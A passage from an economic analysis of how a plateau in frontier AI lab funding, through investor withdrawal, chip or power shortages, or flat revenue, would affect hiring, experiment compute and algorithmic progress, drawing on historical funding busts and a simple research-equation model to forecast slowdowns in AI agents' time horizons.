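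Labs inside the technology giants are better protected, though less than they used to be. Alphabet's cash flow was negative in the third quarter of 2026, and its share price fell by about 12% in a day after it reported its results. Meta announced plans to raise $95 billion by selling shares. These companies could still hire researchers whom failing start-ups let go, so research staff at the surviving labs might keep growing while the total number of AI researchers did not. Across the field, this kind of plateau would slow hiring and spending on chips together, much as the argument claims.

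### If chips or power run short

Besides money, the supply of servers and data centres could limit growth. In August 2026 JPMorgan said the main question for server makers was whether suppliers could deliver fast enough, rather than whether customers wanted to buy. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) forecasts that only about 50–60% of the data-centre capacity scheduled for the following one to two years will open on time. In July, New York became the first American state to halt construction of large new data centres, with a one-year moratorium.

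Larger projects also take longer to complete. Epoch AI estimated the *lead time*, the period between planning a project and using its computing power, at different levels of investment.

| Lab's investment in computing power | What it requires | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About half a year |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
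| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Expanding a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building an advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

On these figures, each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year to a project's lead time. Epoch AI attributes the resulting slowdown in growth to investors' caution as well as construction time. Investors don't want to spend a thousand times as much on a guess, so they increase spending in stages and check the returns after each one. When projects take longer, investors have to wait longer for each check. When Epoch AI made the estimate in 2025, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing power, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, it would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI estimated that longer lead times would delay this to around 2035.

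Epoch AI was confident about the direction of this effect but not its size. Lead times can shrink, as when xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days instead of the one to two years that a project of that size normally takes. Companies can also apply for permits before they have the money. By late 2026 the effect was not visible in spending, since OpenAI's compute spending was growing about threefold a year, faster than the pace Epoch AI had expected to slow. Investors have evidently been willing to commit large sums before seeing returns on earlier projects, as with Anthropic's long-term commitments.

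In a shortage of this kind, a research budget could keep growing in dollars while the number of experiments it paid for hardly changed. A lab can hire researchers with the money it would have spent on chips, which seems to weaken the argument for a joint slowdown. But labs also bid up the price of the available chips, and much of the spare money goes to whoever owns that capacity. Anthropic's third quarter is a small example, when expensive short-term contracts helped push its operating expenses from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion in three months.

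Labs would still have money to hire if they refused to pay the higher prices or had already fixed their prices in long contracts. Even then, the extra researchers would have to share the same machines, and hiring at the recent pace would raise research effort only about 1.35-fold a year.

### If revenue stops growing

AI companies need much more revenue to justify even their current spending. According to 新浪财经, Vicky Redwood of Capital Economics calculates that yearly revenue from customers outside the AI industry must rise tenfold by 2030. Redwood considers this possible, but only if AI disrupts existing companies and jobs much faster than it has so far. Perkins gives a target of $2.5–3 trillion a year by 2030, about 14 times the current level.

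Revenue had not levelled off by late 2026. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year, although quarterly growth slowed from about 144% to about 47%. Anthropic said contractual discounts and lower prices on new models had reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. If rivals with similar models keep cutting prices, revenue could flatten while AI use is still rising.

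When sales stop growing, a lab's managers still decide how to divide its budget, and they could protect research. Suppose that customers use the same amount of AI each year, but better software lets the lab serve them with 20% fewer chips. If serving customers had taken half the lab's computing power, this would free a tenth of its chips. Moving those chips to research, which uses the other half, would give research 20% more computing power without increasing the total budget. But the lab would have to keep the savings rather than pass them on to customers, and competition makes that difficult.

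Investors might also press a lab to turn its spending into profit. Slow-growing firms often return money to shareholders, and a lab whose latest model earned little more than the one before would struggle to justify a growing research budget. But a lab that stopped improving its models could lose customers to a rival. If both pressures mattered, research budgets would probably roughly follow sales, with some variation between labs.

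Of the three cases, a revenue plateau therefore leaves managers the most discretion. Past spending is a poor guide to what they would decide, because labs have never had to manage a long period of flat sales.

### Could a lab with a flat budget keep hiring?

The strongest objection to the argument is that researchers are cheap compared with chips. Staff accounted for only about a tenth of Anthropic's operating expenses in the third quarter of 2026. At that share, a lab with a flat budget could double its staff by modestly cutting its computing power.

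To illustrate how far this would go, suppose a lab has a research budget of 100 units a year, with 15 for staff and 85 for experiments, and pay per person stays the same. The last two columns use the Cobb–Douglas formula, with research effort starting at 1.

| Size of research staff | Cost of staff | Left for experiments | Effort if people have a weight of 0.15 | Effort if people have a weight of 0.33 |
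|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's level | 15 | 85 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 times | 30 | 70 | 0.94 | 1.10 |
| 4 times | 60 | 40 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| 8 times | 120 | Nothing; over budget | – | – |

On a flat budget, the lab could double its staff twice. The first doubling would cut spending on experiments by 18%, and the second would bring the total cut to 53%. If the lab kept growing its staff 2.5-fold a year, it would complete both doublings in about 18 months and could not afford a third. Hiring can therefore continue for a while after the budget stops growing, and anyone who watched only the number of staff could miss the start of the plateau.

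However, moving money from chips to staff increases research effort only if the lab previously employed too few people for its computing power. If the lab had already divided its money in the best way, people would have a weight of 0.15, the same as their share of the budget, and the move would reduce research effort. With a weight of 0.33, which Ho and Whitfill used for labour at OpenAI, the best possible split raises effort by about 11%. When research effort was tripling every year, it grew by that much in about five weeks.

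The objection becomes stronger once we include falling chip prices. *GATE* assumes that the computing power a dollar buys initially grows by 27.5% a year. At that rate, the lab in the example could pay for the same experiments with 67 units after one year, 52 after two and 41 after three. If it spent the savings on staff, it could nearly quadruple their number in three years without cutting any experiments. That is growth of about 1.6-fold a year, at least as fast as some plausible estimates of research staff growth during the boom.

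Even so, using the savings to hire would raise research effort by only about 57% over the three years, if people have a weight of 0.33. Spending the same money on more experiments would raise it by about 63%. Tripling every year would have raised it 27-fold. Cheaper chips also help only when the lab buys or rents new capacity at current prices, so they don't lower the cost of chips it already owns or of long-term contracts at a fixed price.

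The objection therefore defeats a simple version of the argument, in which hiring has to stop as soon as budgets stop growing. It is much weaker against the claim that growth in research effort would slow sharply. Researchers account for a small share of spending, which makes it affordable to hire more of them but also suggests that they are not what limits the research.

### What extra money buys when researchers are scarce

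The example assumes that a lab can hire twice as many people at the same pay. If skilled researchers are scarce, some of the extra money only raises existing researchers' pay. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), the economist Austan Goolsbee found this effect in American government research spending. Most research money pays salaries, and higher pay increases the number of scientists only slowly, so a significant part of any increase in funding goes into higher wages. He concluded that standard estimates of how well such funding works could be 30–50% too high.

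In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The same amount would pay a hundred people $1 million each, if that many people with the right skills were available. A researcher who moves from OpenAI to Meta for such a bonus adds to Meta's staff without increasing the total number of AI researchers.

*GATE* includes this effect through an elasticity of 0.35 between money and research labour, so a 1% increase in spending brings about 0.35% more labour. Doubling the money raises labour by 27%, and doubling the labour takes about seven times as much money. The model multiplies this elasticity by a λ of 0.4, taken from research on the chess program Stockfish, to get 0.14, so doubling research spending raises the pace of software progress by only 10%, compared with 32% if all the money bought extra labour.

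With an elasticity of 0.35, the lab in the example could not afford to double its staff even once, because that would cost 109 units, more than its entire research budget. If the lab doubled its spending on staff to 30 units, it would gain 27% more labour but lose 18% of its experiments. Its research effort would fall by about 5%, even with the higher weight for people.

The figure of 0.35 is an assumption, though, and *GATE* allows values from 0.25 to 1. Anthropic's accounts offer a rough comparison. Its staff costs rose 5.9-fold in a year, while its headcount rose about 2.7-fold. Dividing the logarithm of the headcount increase by the logarithm of the cost increase gives an elasticity of 0.56. Sharply rising share prices explain much of the increase in pay, so the company might have been able to hire the same people for less. But it also recruited many of them from other employers, so the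 elasticity for the field as a whole could be lower.

In a plateau, one lab with a flat budget can hire from weaker rivals without raising pay very much, but all labs together can't add staff unless people enter the field. Pay may stop rising once every lab's budget is flat, in which case each dollar will buy more labour than it did in the boom.

New people also take years to train. Most students who started an undergraduate degree in autumn 2026 will not finish before about 2030. Even if high pay drew more of them towards AI research, few would be ready before a plateau in 2028.

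### Better algorithms can postpone the plateau

So far, money has determined the amount of research that labs do. Research also affects how much money they have, because better algorithms can make AI more useful and cheaper to sell. Epoch AI described this link in early 2025, weeks after DeepSeek released its efficient R1 model and many commentators predicted that labs would soon need fewer chips.

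Epoch AI gives two reasons why efficiency can raise spending. Better algorithms make a large training run more worthwhile, because the same computing power produces a more capable model. They also make AI services cheaper and better, which leads customers to use AI in place of other things, including human labour.

A price cut can raise or lower total revenue, depending on how much more AI customers use in response. Suppose an improvement lets labs halve their prices. Revenue then rises by 50% if customers use three times as much AI, but falls by 30% if they use only 40% more. Usage is likely to grow more when AI can take over new kinds of work, and less when most customers already have a model that meets their needs.

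In the period that Epoch AI studied, compute spending increased more than a thousandfold while algorithms rapidly became more efficient. Efficiency gains therefore don't always reduce spending, but this doesn't prove that they caused the increase. Investors may have spent more because they expected AI to become valuable, whatever happened to the cost of training.

The history of ordinary computers suggests that this may not last. Computers' share of the American economy rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% in 2000, as computation became far cheaper. After the dot-com crash their share fell, although computation kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI thinks people may have already had most of the computers and phones they wanted. It expects a different result for AI if AI can replace workers on a large scale. American spending on computing hardware was about 0.6% of GDP, while wages and other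 payments to workers were about 60%, so a full substitute for labour could support a hundredfold increase in compute spending.

The link could delay a plateau caused by weak revenue, since a lab could use better methods to build products that customers would pay more for. It would help less if chips ran short, although each chip would do more useful work. If investors withdrew, lower costs could help a lab survive without them, unless competition forced it to cut prices by the same amount. Rivals can often copy a model cheaply by training on its outputs, and then most of the benefit goes to customers rather than to the lab that paid for the research.

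The same link can prolong a plateau that has already begun. If flat budgets slow algorithmic progress, new models improve less from year to year, customers have less reason to spend more, and budgets stay flat for longer. A lab that expects this has good reason to cut research last. But if it has signed long contracts for computing power, it may be unable to cut much of the spending it would rather cut first.

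## What happened to research in the past when its funding stopped growing?

No frontier lab has had a funding plateau, but other research booms have ended. When they did, hiring or new grants usually fell within about two years, while results changed later, by less, or in ways that nobody could measure well. Most of the evidence comes from cuts, which are harsher than a plateau, and from fields where the main cost was salaries rather than computing power.

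### The AI funding collapses

AI researchers have been through two funding collapses, known as AI winters. The first came in stages. In 1966 a committee advising the American government was very sceptical of machine translation, and the government sharply cut its support for the field. In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill concluded in 1973 that no part of AI had made the major impact its researchers had promised. The government then ended support for AI at most British universities.

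The US Defense Department paid for much of American AI research. Gross, Sampat and Zhang (2026), in *Retreating from Science*, found that the department's funding of university research in all fields fell by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s and never fully recovered. Universities ended up with fewer scientists, trained fewer PhDs and produced less research. Early-career scientists who had defence money in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave, and many went to industry.

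The damage to technology took longer to appear. In the areas of defence technology most exposed to the cuts, patents that drew on science increased at first, then declined for a long time. One plausible reason is that scientists took what they already knew to companies, while universities trained fewer people to make new discoveries.

Money for AI returned in the 1980s. The US government began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over ten years. Companies bought Lisp machines, computers designed for the programming language that most AI researchers then used. Only about 7,000 of these machines existed by 1988, and cheaper general-purpose computers soon did the same work. Lisp Machines, Inc., a manufacturer, went bankrupt in 1987. That year, new management at the Defense Department's research agency began to make deep cuts to the AI part of the initiative.

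Nobody has good figures for how many people left AI after 1987 or how much progress slowed. Many researchers stayed in the field but called their work something else, such as machine learning or informatics, so counting only projects labeled "AI" would exaggerate the decline.

It is also unclear how much of any slowdown was due to lack of money. At a conference in 1984, Roger Schank and John McDermott, who had worked in AI through the cuts of the 1970s, warned that another collapse could follow. They expected pessimism to spread from researchers to the press, then funders to cut back and serious research to end. In that sequence, disappointing results come before the cuts, so slow progress afterwards might reflect the limits of the methods.

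During the AI winters, AI research depended on a few funders, as it does now, and it suffered when they lost confidence. But today's labs have paying customers, and they would keep most of their staff and chips in a plateau. The winters are therefore better evidence about the effects of a full withdrawal of investment than about those of a plateau.

### Young technology firms and the crash of 2000

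The firms that boomed before the crash of 2000 paid for research by selling shares, much as Anthropic did in its early years. *Public Entrants, Public Equity Finance and Creative Destruction in the High-Tech Sector* (Brown and Petersen, 2007) covers six American industries, including drugs, computers and electronic components. The typical firm was about six years old when it went public, with around 80 employees and almost no debt. Over the next five years, the average firm spent 1.17 times its initial assets on R&D. It raised 1.36 times those assets by selling more shares, while its own operations brought in 0.52 times those assets before R&D costs.

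This source of money then rose and fell sharply. The Nasdaq index, which tracks the exchange where nearly all these firms were listed, rose from 1,574 at the start of 1998 to more than 5,000 in 2000, then fell to about 1,100 by August 2002. In the six industries, the number of firms joining the stock market fell from about 87 a year in the 1990s to 52 a year in 2000–2004, even counting those that joined before the crash.

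R&D at recently listed firms rose and fell with the money they raised by selling shares, while older firms in the same industries barely changed their R&D. This suggests that money was the cause, since older firms should also have cut back if research had become less promising. However, the young firms may have been working on riskier products. In a statistical model covering 1970 to 2004, each extra dollar that a young firm raised from new shares came with about 15 cents more R&D in the same year. Brown, Fazzari and Petersen (2009), in *Financing Innovation and Growth*, conclude that changes in the supply of finance to young firms can explain most of the R&D boom of the 1990s.

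Evidence from Europe is mixed. Martinsson (2009), in *Equity Financing and Innovation*, found a similar pattern in Britain, where share sales by newly listed technology firms fell from 103% of their assets at the peak to 41% in 2001, and their R&D then declined. In nine other European countries, share sales fell even more steeply, from 70% of assets to 9%, but he found no link between share sales and R&D there. New firms in those countries had sold fewer shares before the fall and relied more on their own cash flow.

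Even in America, R&D didn't fall as fast as share prices. Most corporate R&D spending goes on researchers' salaries, and firms are reluctant to dismiss people they have spent years training, who might also take secrets to a rival. Brown and Petersen later estimated, in *Cash holdings and R&D smoothing* (2011), that young firms used their cash reserves to reduce the swings in R&D by about 75% between 1998 and 2002.

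Total American R&D spending fell in 2002, more than a year after the crash began. It was the first decline in almost 50 years, but it lasted only one year, according to *Research and Development*, a chapter in an official survey of American science. Growth accelerated again in 2003 and 2004.

These studies measured spending rather than discoveries, so they can't show how much the crash slowed technical progress. Chip density, at least, kept doubling about every two years. Large, established companies made most of the leading chips, and such companies hardly cut their R&D.

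Google DeepMind and Meta's AI group belong to companies of this kind. Anthropic and OpenAI are more like the young firms, although Anthropic now has large revenues and enough cash and credit to cover two years of expenses. The comparison is weaker on how the labs would save money. A software firm in 2001 had little to cut besides staff, whereas a frontier lab could let short-term chip contracts expire and scale back its experiments before cutting researchers.

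### The NIH after its budget doubled

Funding for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of basic research in biology, came much closer to a plateau. Its budget rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. It then grew by 3% in 2004 and 2.2% in 2005, and stayed flat in 2006 and 2007. After inflation, spending was 6.6% lower in 2007 than in 2004. Freeman and Van Reenen studied the effects in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (2009) as a warning to other agencies hoping for a similar boom.

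The table shows what happened to the NIH's main grants for individual scientists and their teams.

| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications from scientists with earlier NIH grants | 13,666 | 16,325 | 19,822 |
| Grants to them | 4,782 | 5,730 | 4,677 |
| Success rate | 35.0% | 35.1% | 23.6% |
| Applications from possible first-time winners | 6,817 | 8,377 | 9,399 |
| Grants to them | 1,545 | 1,720 | 1,384 |
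| Success rate | 22.7% | 20.5% | 14.7% |

In 2006 the NIH made fewer of these grants than in 1998, even though its budget was nearly twice as large. One reason is that the average award for a new project rose by 59% between 1997 and 2003, before adjusting for inflation. Grants also run for several years, so the NIH had probably already committed much of its later budgets to grants made during the boom. An AI lab that signs long contracts for computing power during a boom could have the same problem.

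First-time applicants' success rate dropped from 20.5% to 16.8% in the first year of slow growth. Scientists reacted by writing more proposals, which left less time for research. Between 2003 and 2006, proposals for new projects rose by 18% while the number funded fell by 20%. By 2007 the average funded project had taken 2.1 submissions, up from 1.7 in 2003. Teams in an AI lab might lose time in a similar way if they compete for a fixed number of chips.

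While the budget was doubling, the number of biology postdocs (researchers with a PhD in temporary posts) grew by 18% and the number of senior life sciences faculty grew by 13%. Neither group grew afterwards. In the NIH's own laboratories, the number of lead scientists fell by 9%.

Young scientists suffered most, and simple arithmetic explains part of the reason. Freeman and Van Reenen use a standard formula for the size of a workforce, in which δ is the proportion of people who leave each year:

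researchers this year = new recruits + (1 − δ) × researchers last year

A lab with 1,000 researchers that loses a tenth of them each year would have to hire 1,600 people to reach 2,500 the next year. If it then stayed at 2,500, it would need only 250 recruits a year, so hiring would fall by 84% without any dismissals. Students who chose the field during the boom would finish their training to find most of the openings gone. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, an article on the NIH, likewise reports that the bad effects began immediately after the doubling of the agency's budget ended.

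An effect on results is much harder to find. The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories grew at a steady rate after 1999, with no clear acceleration from the extra money. Freeman and Van Reenen also cite a study that compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant with others who narrowly missed one. Winning had only a small effect on how much they published. However, scientists who miss one grant can often find money elsewhere, which would be difficult if funding stopped growing across the whole field.

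Doubling the money may have had a large effect even though paper counts were steady. It may have improved the quality of the papers, or output might have slowed without it. Freeman and Van Reenen admit that they can't rule out either possibility. If the doubling did do little for output, a plateau may not do much harm either.

Their own explanation is that money arrived too fast for laboratories to use it well. They assume that disruption grows faster than expansion. If it rises with the square of the number of laboratories opened in a year, opening five in one year causes 25 units of disruption, while opening one a year for five years causes only five. Disruption should therefore fall when an AI lab stops hiring. Experienced researchers at a fast-growing lab spend part of their time recruiting and training newcomers, and they get that time back when hiring stops, which could hide the effects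 of a plateau for a year or so.

The gain could be larger in AI than in biology, because AI's boom has been far more extreme. The NIH's budget grew by about 14% a year during the doubling, while Anthropic's total staff has recently grown 2.7-fold a year. Both fields depend heavily on a few sources of money. But biologists had to win grants to keep their laboratories open, whereas managers at an AI company can move people and chips to the most promising work without waiting for outside reviewers.

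### Sudden cuts to university grants

In all this evidence, fading prospects could have caused the decline in both a field's funding and its results, because funders tend to give more money to fields that look promising. *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) looked for funding cuts unrelated to a field's prospects.

Babina and colleagues used records of every grant and grant employee at 22 American universities between 2001 and 2017, and identified 61 narrow research fields in which federal funding had suddenly fallen by at least 40% in a year and later recovered. Funding in these fields showed no sign of decline before the cuts. This pattern suggests that the cuts had causes such as budget shortfalls in Washington rather than a shortage of good ideas. The researchers then compared about 1,300 people who had depended on money from these fields with 16,700 people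 in fields without such a cut.

The average field lost about half its federal money but got it back in less than three years. Individual researchers' federal funding fell by 28% on average and stayed low for years, even after their field's budget recovered. These effects came from researchers who had not recently won a grant and needed a new one. Private money made up for some of the loss, so researchers' total funding fell by only 14%.

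Many people left academic research. The cuts reduced people's chance of working at a university by about 30%. Publications fell by about 15%, starting in the second or third year after the cuts, though the timing is uncertain because the yearly estimates are noisy. The lost papers tended to be more focused on basic research and more often cited. Patents roughly doubled from a low base. The additional patents were typically of lower quality and more often belonged to private companies. People's chance of starting a technology firm fell by about 80%.

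Taken at face value, a 14% fall in total funding and a 15% fall in publications suggest that output changes roughly in proportion to funding, so λ, the exponent on research effort, would be close to 1. The fall in publications probably overstates the fall in research, because people who moved to companies may have kept making discoveries without publishing them. Babina and colleagues' data also covered many fields, but they could match researchers only to biomedical papers.

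This is the four-step argument's best evidence that cutting money reduces research, but it is a weaker guide to how much a plateau in AI funding would matter. These researchers lost money while the rest of science carried on as usual, and companies replaced part of the loss. If funding stopped growing across AI, there might be no other source to make up the shortfall. However, these researchers' funding fell, whereas a plateau would leave research budgets near their peak.

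The delay between a funding cut and a drop in output is more applicable to AI labs. Research already under way when funding was cut could still lead to papers for a year or two. An AI lab's results might hold up for less time, since labs release new models more often than university groups finish projects. But if a lab lost researchers during a brief plateau, the harm could outlast the plateau, just as past cuts had lasting effects on scientists whose fields regained their funding within three years.

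### Important methods from lean years

Some of the most important methods in AI come from years when money was scarce. Backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, calculates how much each weight contributed to an error so that training can adjust the weights. Paul Werbos proposed it for neural networks in his 1974 doctoral thesis, the year after Lighthill's report. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986, when AI funding was booming but most of the money went to programs built from hand-written rules. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, in 1997, during the second AI winter. An LSTM can retain information over long sequences, which makes it useful for speech and text.

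One person or a few people with ordinary computers produced each of these ideas, so the early stages of research evidently don't always need a large budget. If the next important idea can be found the same way, freezing the budgets of the largest labs might not delay its discovery.

Both methods then took a long time to become useful. Neural networks trained with backpropagation did not take over image recognition until 2012, 26 years after the 1986 paper. If chip density doubled every two years, it grew about 8,000-fold in that time. LSTMs took almost two decades to reach large-scale use in speech recognition and translation. Besides more computing power, researchers needed much larger training datasets and various smaller improvements.

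The long wait matters because an idea in a thesis doesn't count as algorithmic progress until someone can use it to train a better or cheaper model. A method that was cheap to invent can therefore be very expensive to prove useful. Historical examples of cheap invention are weak evidence that labs could keep tripling efficiency every year without more money.

They are also a biased sample, since they include the methods that survived the lean years but not those that were never found because a researcher left for another job. Babina and colleagues found that cuts mainly reduced basic, highly cited papers, which suggests that some of the missing ideas would have been important.

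A researcher during an AI plateau would still be far better equipped than Werbos or Hochreiter, because labs would keep an enormous stock of chips. Some neglected older ideas might already be practical on those chips, but others might show a benefit only in training runs a hundred times as large as today's. At the recent growth rate of fourfold a year, labs would reach that size in a little over three years. With a flat budget and chips that give 27.5% more computing power per dollar each year, the initial rate that *GATE* assumes, reaching it would take about 19 years unless labs moved chips from other work.

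## How much would algorithmic progress slow, and how soon?

When research funding stopped growing in the past, results usually changed later and less than hiring did. None of those cases is a good guide to how fast a lab's algorithmic efficiency would rise on a flat budget. We can use the research equation to estimate this, but only after choosing a value for β, the exponent that sets how much harder improvements become to find as efficiency rises.

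### Research effort that stops growing

If research effort (R) is fixed, efficiency (A) is the only quantity in the equation that still changes. Set A to 1 on the day effort stops growing, and call its growth rate on that day g₀. The path of A then follows in three steps:

1. The equation becomes: yearly gain in A = g₀ × A^(1−β).
2. Rearranging this shows that A^β rises by the same amount, β × g₀, every year.
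3. A^β starts at 1, so after t years it has reached 1 + βg₀t. This gives A(t) = (1 + βg₀t)^(1/β).

Efficiency never stops rising, but its growth rate falls to g₀ / (1 + βg₀t). If β is 1, efficiency rises by the same amount each year. If β is 0.5, the square root of efficiency rises by the same amount each year.

The table starts from the usual estimate that efficiency triples each year, so g₀ is 1.10.

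| Years since effort stopped growing | Efficiency if it still tripled yearly | Efficiency if λ and β are 0.5 | Efficiency if λ and β are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 9 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 243 | 14 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 59,000 | 42 | 12 |

The returns to research (r) are 1 in both of the last two columns, but over ten years efficiency grows 12-fold in one and 42-fold in the other, a 3.5-fold difference. The chess program Stockfish, whose β was 0.48, suggests the higher path, with a gain of about 46-fold. The difference between the two paths is small compared with the 59,000-fold gain that the lab has missed.

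The growth rate halves after 1/(βg₀) years, which is 11 months if β is 1 and 22 months if β is 0.5. If progress was steady before effort stopped growing, βg₀ equals λ times the old growth rate of effort. In that case, the timing depends on how fast effort used to grow and on λ, the exponent that determines how much more a larger effort finds, but not on how fast algorithms were improving, which is one of the least certain numbers in the debate.

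If efficiency had been growing tenfold a year while effort tripled annually, r would be 2.1. With λ at 1, the growth rate would still halve in 11 months. The lab's efficiency would grow far more over the following decade, about 180-fold, but it would also fall much further behind its old trend, which would have brought a ten-billion-fold gain.

These paths fit the forecast by 80,000 Hours quite well. If training compute grew by 50% a year while research effort stayed flat, effective compute would take 5.4 years with β at 0.5, or 6.9 years with β at 1, to grow as much as it would in two years at the old rates. Both figures are within Todd's range of five to seven years.

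Outsiders would struggle to detect the slowdown at first. In the first year, efficiency would rise 2.1-fold or 2.4-fold instead of threefold, and both figures fall within Ho's 80% range for the recent pace, which runs from twofold to fiftyfold. Labs might not detect it much sooner, because people hired just before the plateau would still be learning the job, so effective research effort would keep rising for some months after the last of them arrived.

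### Research effort that grows more slowly

Assuming flat research effort is more pessimistic than assuming a flat budget, because a flat budget buys more computing power as chips get cheaper. If a lab keeps its staff and annual experiment spending constant while computing power per dollar grows by 27.5% a year, and experiment compute has a weight of two-thirds, research effort grows by about 18% a year. Growth of 20% is a reasonable round figure for a funding plateau, at least while chips keep getting cheaper at that rate and the lab can buy at current prices.

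In the long run, efficiency grows at r times the growth rate of effort, so the two slow down in the same proportion whatever r is. If effort goes from tripling every year to growing 20% a year, its growth rate falls from 1.10 to 0.18, a sixth of its old level. If r is 1, the growth rate of efficiency falls by the same amount. Higher returns make progress faster both before and after the slowdown. If r is 2, for example, the growth rate of efficiency falls from 2.20 to 0.36, which is also a sixth of its old level.

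Progress takes time to reach its new rate. Close to the new steady rate, the research equation implies that the remaining gap halves every

ln 2 / (λ × g_R) years.

With λ at 1, this half-life is 0.6 years if effort triples every year and 3.8 years if it grows by 20%. Efficiency settles quickly when effort grows fast, because the effort made after the change soon far exceeds all the effort before it. When effort grows slowly, the old pace affects efficiency for much longer.

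After a lab's budget levels off, its growth rate falls much faster at first than the 3.8-year half-life implies, because the half-life formula applies only near the new rate. If λ and β are both 1 and the lab's effort goes from tripling each year to growing 20% a year, half of the fall happens within ten months and 90% within five years. With both exponents at 0.5, each stage takes twice as long.

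After ten years, the modest growth in effort would leave efficiency more than twice as high as it would be if effort were flat. Efficiency would be 32 times its starting level instead of 12 times with exponents of 1, and 99 times instead of 42 times with exponents of 0.5.

These examples all assume that effort growth changes overnight. If growth in computing power instead slows gradually, as Epoch AI expects, efficiency growth would also slow gradually, lagging behind effort growth. It would then be hard to say when the slowdown began.

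### A forecast based on OpenAI's compute

In November 2025, Whitfill and colleagues used the same equation to forecast how a slowdown in computing power would affect the *time horizon* of AI agents. METR, an organisation that tests what such agents can do, developed this measure. A model has a time horizon of one hour at 50% reliability if it succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR found that this horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

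The model assumes that the time horizon depends only on effective compute. Algorithmic efficiency grows according to the research equation, but with experiment compute as the only input. The model leaves out both human researchers and AI systems that do research, because computing power may be what limits research. As Whitfill and colleagues point out, this rules out self-sustaining acceleration by assumption, so their forecasts apply only until such an acceleration begins, if it does.

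They also assume that training and experiments keep constant shares of a lab's R&D compute, and that efficiency adjusts immediately to any change in its growth. Together these assumptions give a simple rule:

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth of R&D compute

Here γ measures how much longer the tasks become when training compute rises and the algorithms stay the same. The 1 stands for the direct effect of larger training runs, and r for the better algorithms that come from more experiments. If growth in compute halves, growth in the time horizon halves too.

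The rule holds only if γ is constant, and they argue that the historical record implies this. They estimated OpenAI's R&D compute from 2018 to 2025 using its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, leaving out the chips used to serve customers. To convert dollars into arithmetic operations, they had to guess which chips OpenAI used, what it paid for them and how heavily it used them. On a logarithmic scale, both compute and the time horizon rose in roughly straight lines, with nearly the same slope. If both grew at constant rates, the link between them should also be constant.

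To check this, they compared models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in each family differ greatly in size but share nearly the same training methods, so comparing them isolates the effect of training compute. They measured the Llama models' time horizons on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does, and estimated other horizons from scores on standard benchmarks.

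A single slope fitted all 30 data points well, accounting for 91% of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark. The largest models did a little worse than the line predicted, possibly because Meta trained its Llama models on the same text regardless of size, so the ratio of training data to model size varied. Adjusting for this raised the share of variation explained to 95%. The estimated γ was about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute gives a time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

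The test supports only half of the model. It shows how capability rises with training compute when algorithms are fixed, over about four orders of magnitude. It doesn't measure whether more experiments produce better algorithms, which is the half that matters most for the argument about a plateau. Whitfill and colleagues call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. It assumes that spending keeps growing at the 2029–2030 rate after that, and that the computing power a dollar buys keeps improving at its 2018–2025 pace. On this path, compute grows almost as fast as before until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

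AI agents would then reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress needed to reach them happens after growth has slowed. Agents that are already close to a milestone in 2028 may reach it on time.

The delays grow if longer training runs bring diminishing gains, as the results for the largest models hint. In a version of the forecast that allows for this, models reach a one-week horizon at 50% reliability seven years late instead of two.

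In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the calculation, assuming a return to research of 0.95 and staff growth of 1.6-fold a year. They find that halving compute growth alone would cut growth in the time horizon by about 45%, while halving both compute and staff growth would cut it by 50%. They appear to give labour a weight of 0.67, the weight Ho and Whitfill had given to computing power. If labour's weight were 0.33, halving compute growth alone would produce a cut of about 47%, so hiring would matter even less.

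These percentages describe the growth of AI capability, including the direct effect of larger training runs. Algorithmic progress depends more on staff than capability growth does. If labour has a weight of one-third, staff grows 2.5-fold a year and experiment compute grows 3.3-fold, then halving the growth rate of compute alone would eventually cut the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by 36%. Ending staff growth while compute kept growing as before would cut it by 28%. With these weights, a plateau slows algorithmic progress mainly by ending growth in experiment compute.

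The time horizon no longer follows its old trend. By October 2026, it was doubling every four months, or growing eightfold a year, according to 80,000 Hours. If growth in the horizon were still proportional to growth in compute, OpenAI's R&D compute would also have to grow about eightfold a year. Its compute spending was growing only about threefold a year, and cheaper chips can't make up the difference.

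One likely cause is that labs shifted their training compute toward training models to reason by trial and error, which went from a tiny share in 2024 to the majority by 2026. For two years, labs could expand this training much faster than their total compute. They can't do so again now that it takes up most of that compute, and 80,000 Hours expects it to grow in line with total training compute from now on. If this shift was the main cause, the time horizon may return to something like its old relationship with compute, from a higher starting point, but it may not if the cause was AI systems speeding up research.

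### Is the transition over in months?

Whitfill and colleagues ignore the transition because, they argue, compute is growing so quickly that efficiency growth gets halfway to its new rate within months. They add that this half-life would be slightly longer during a slowdown but still fairly short.

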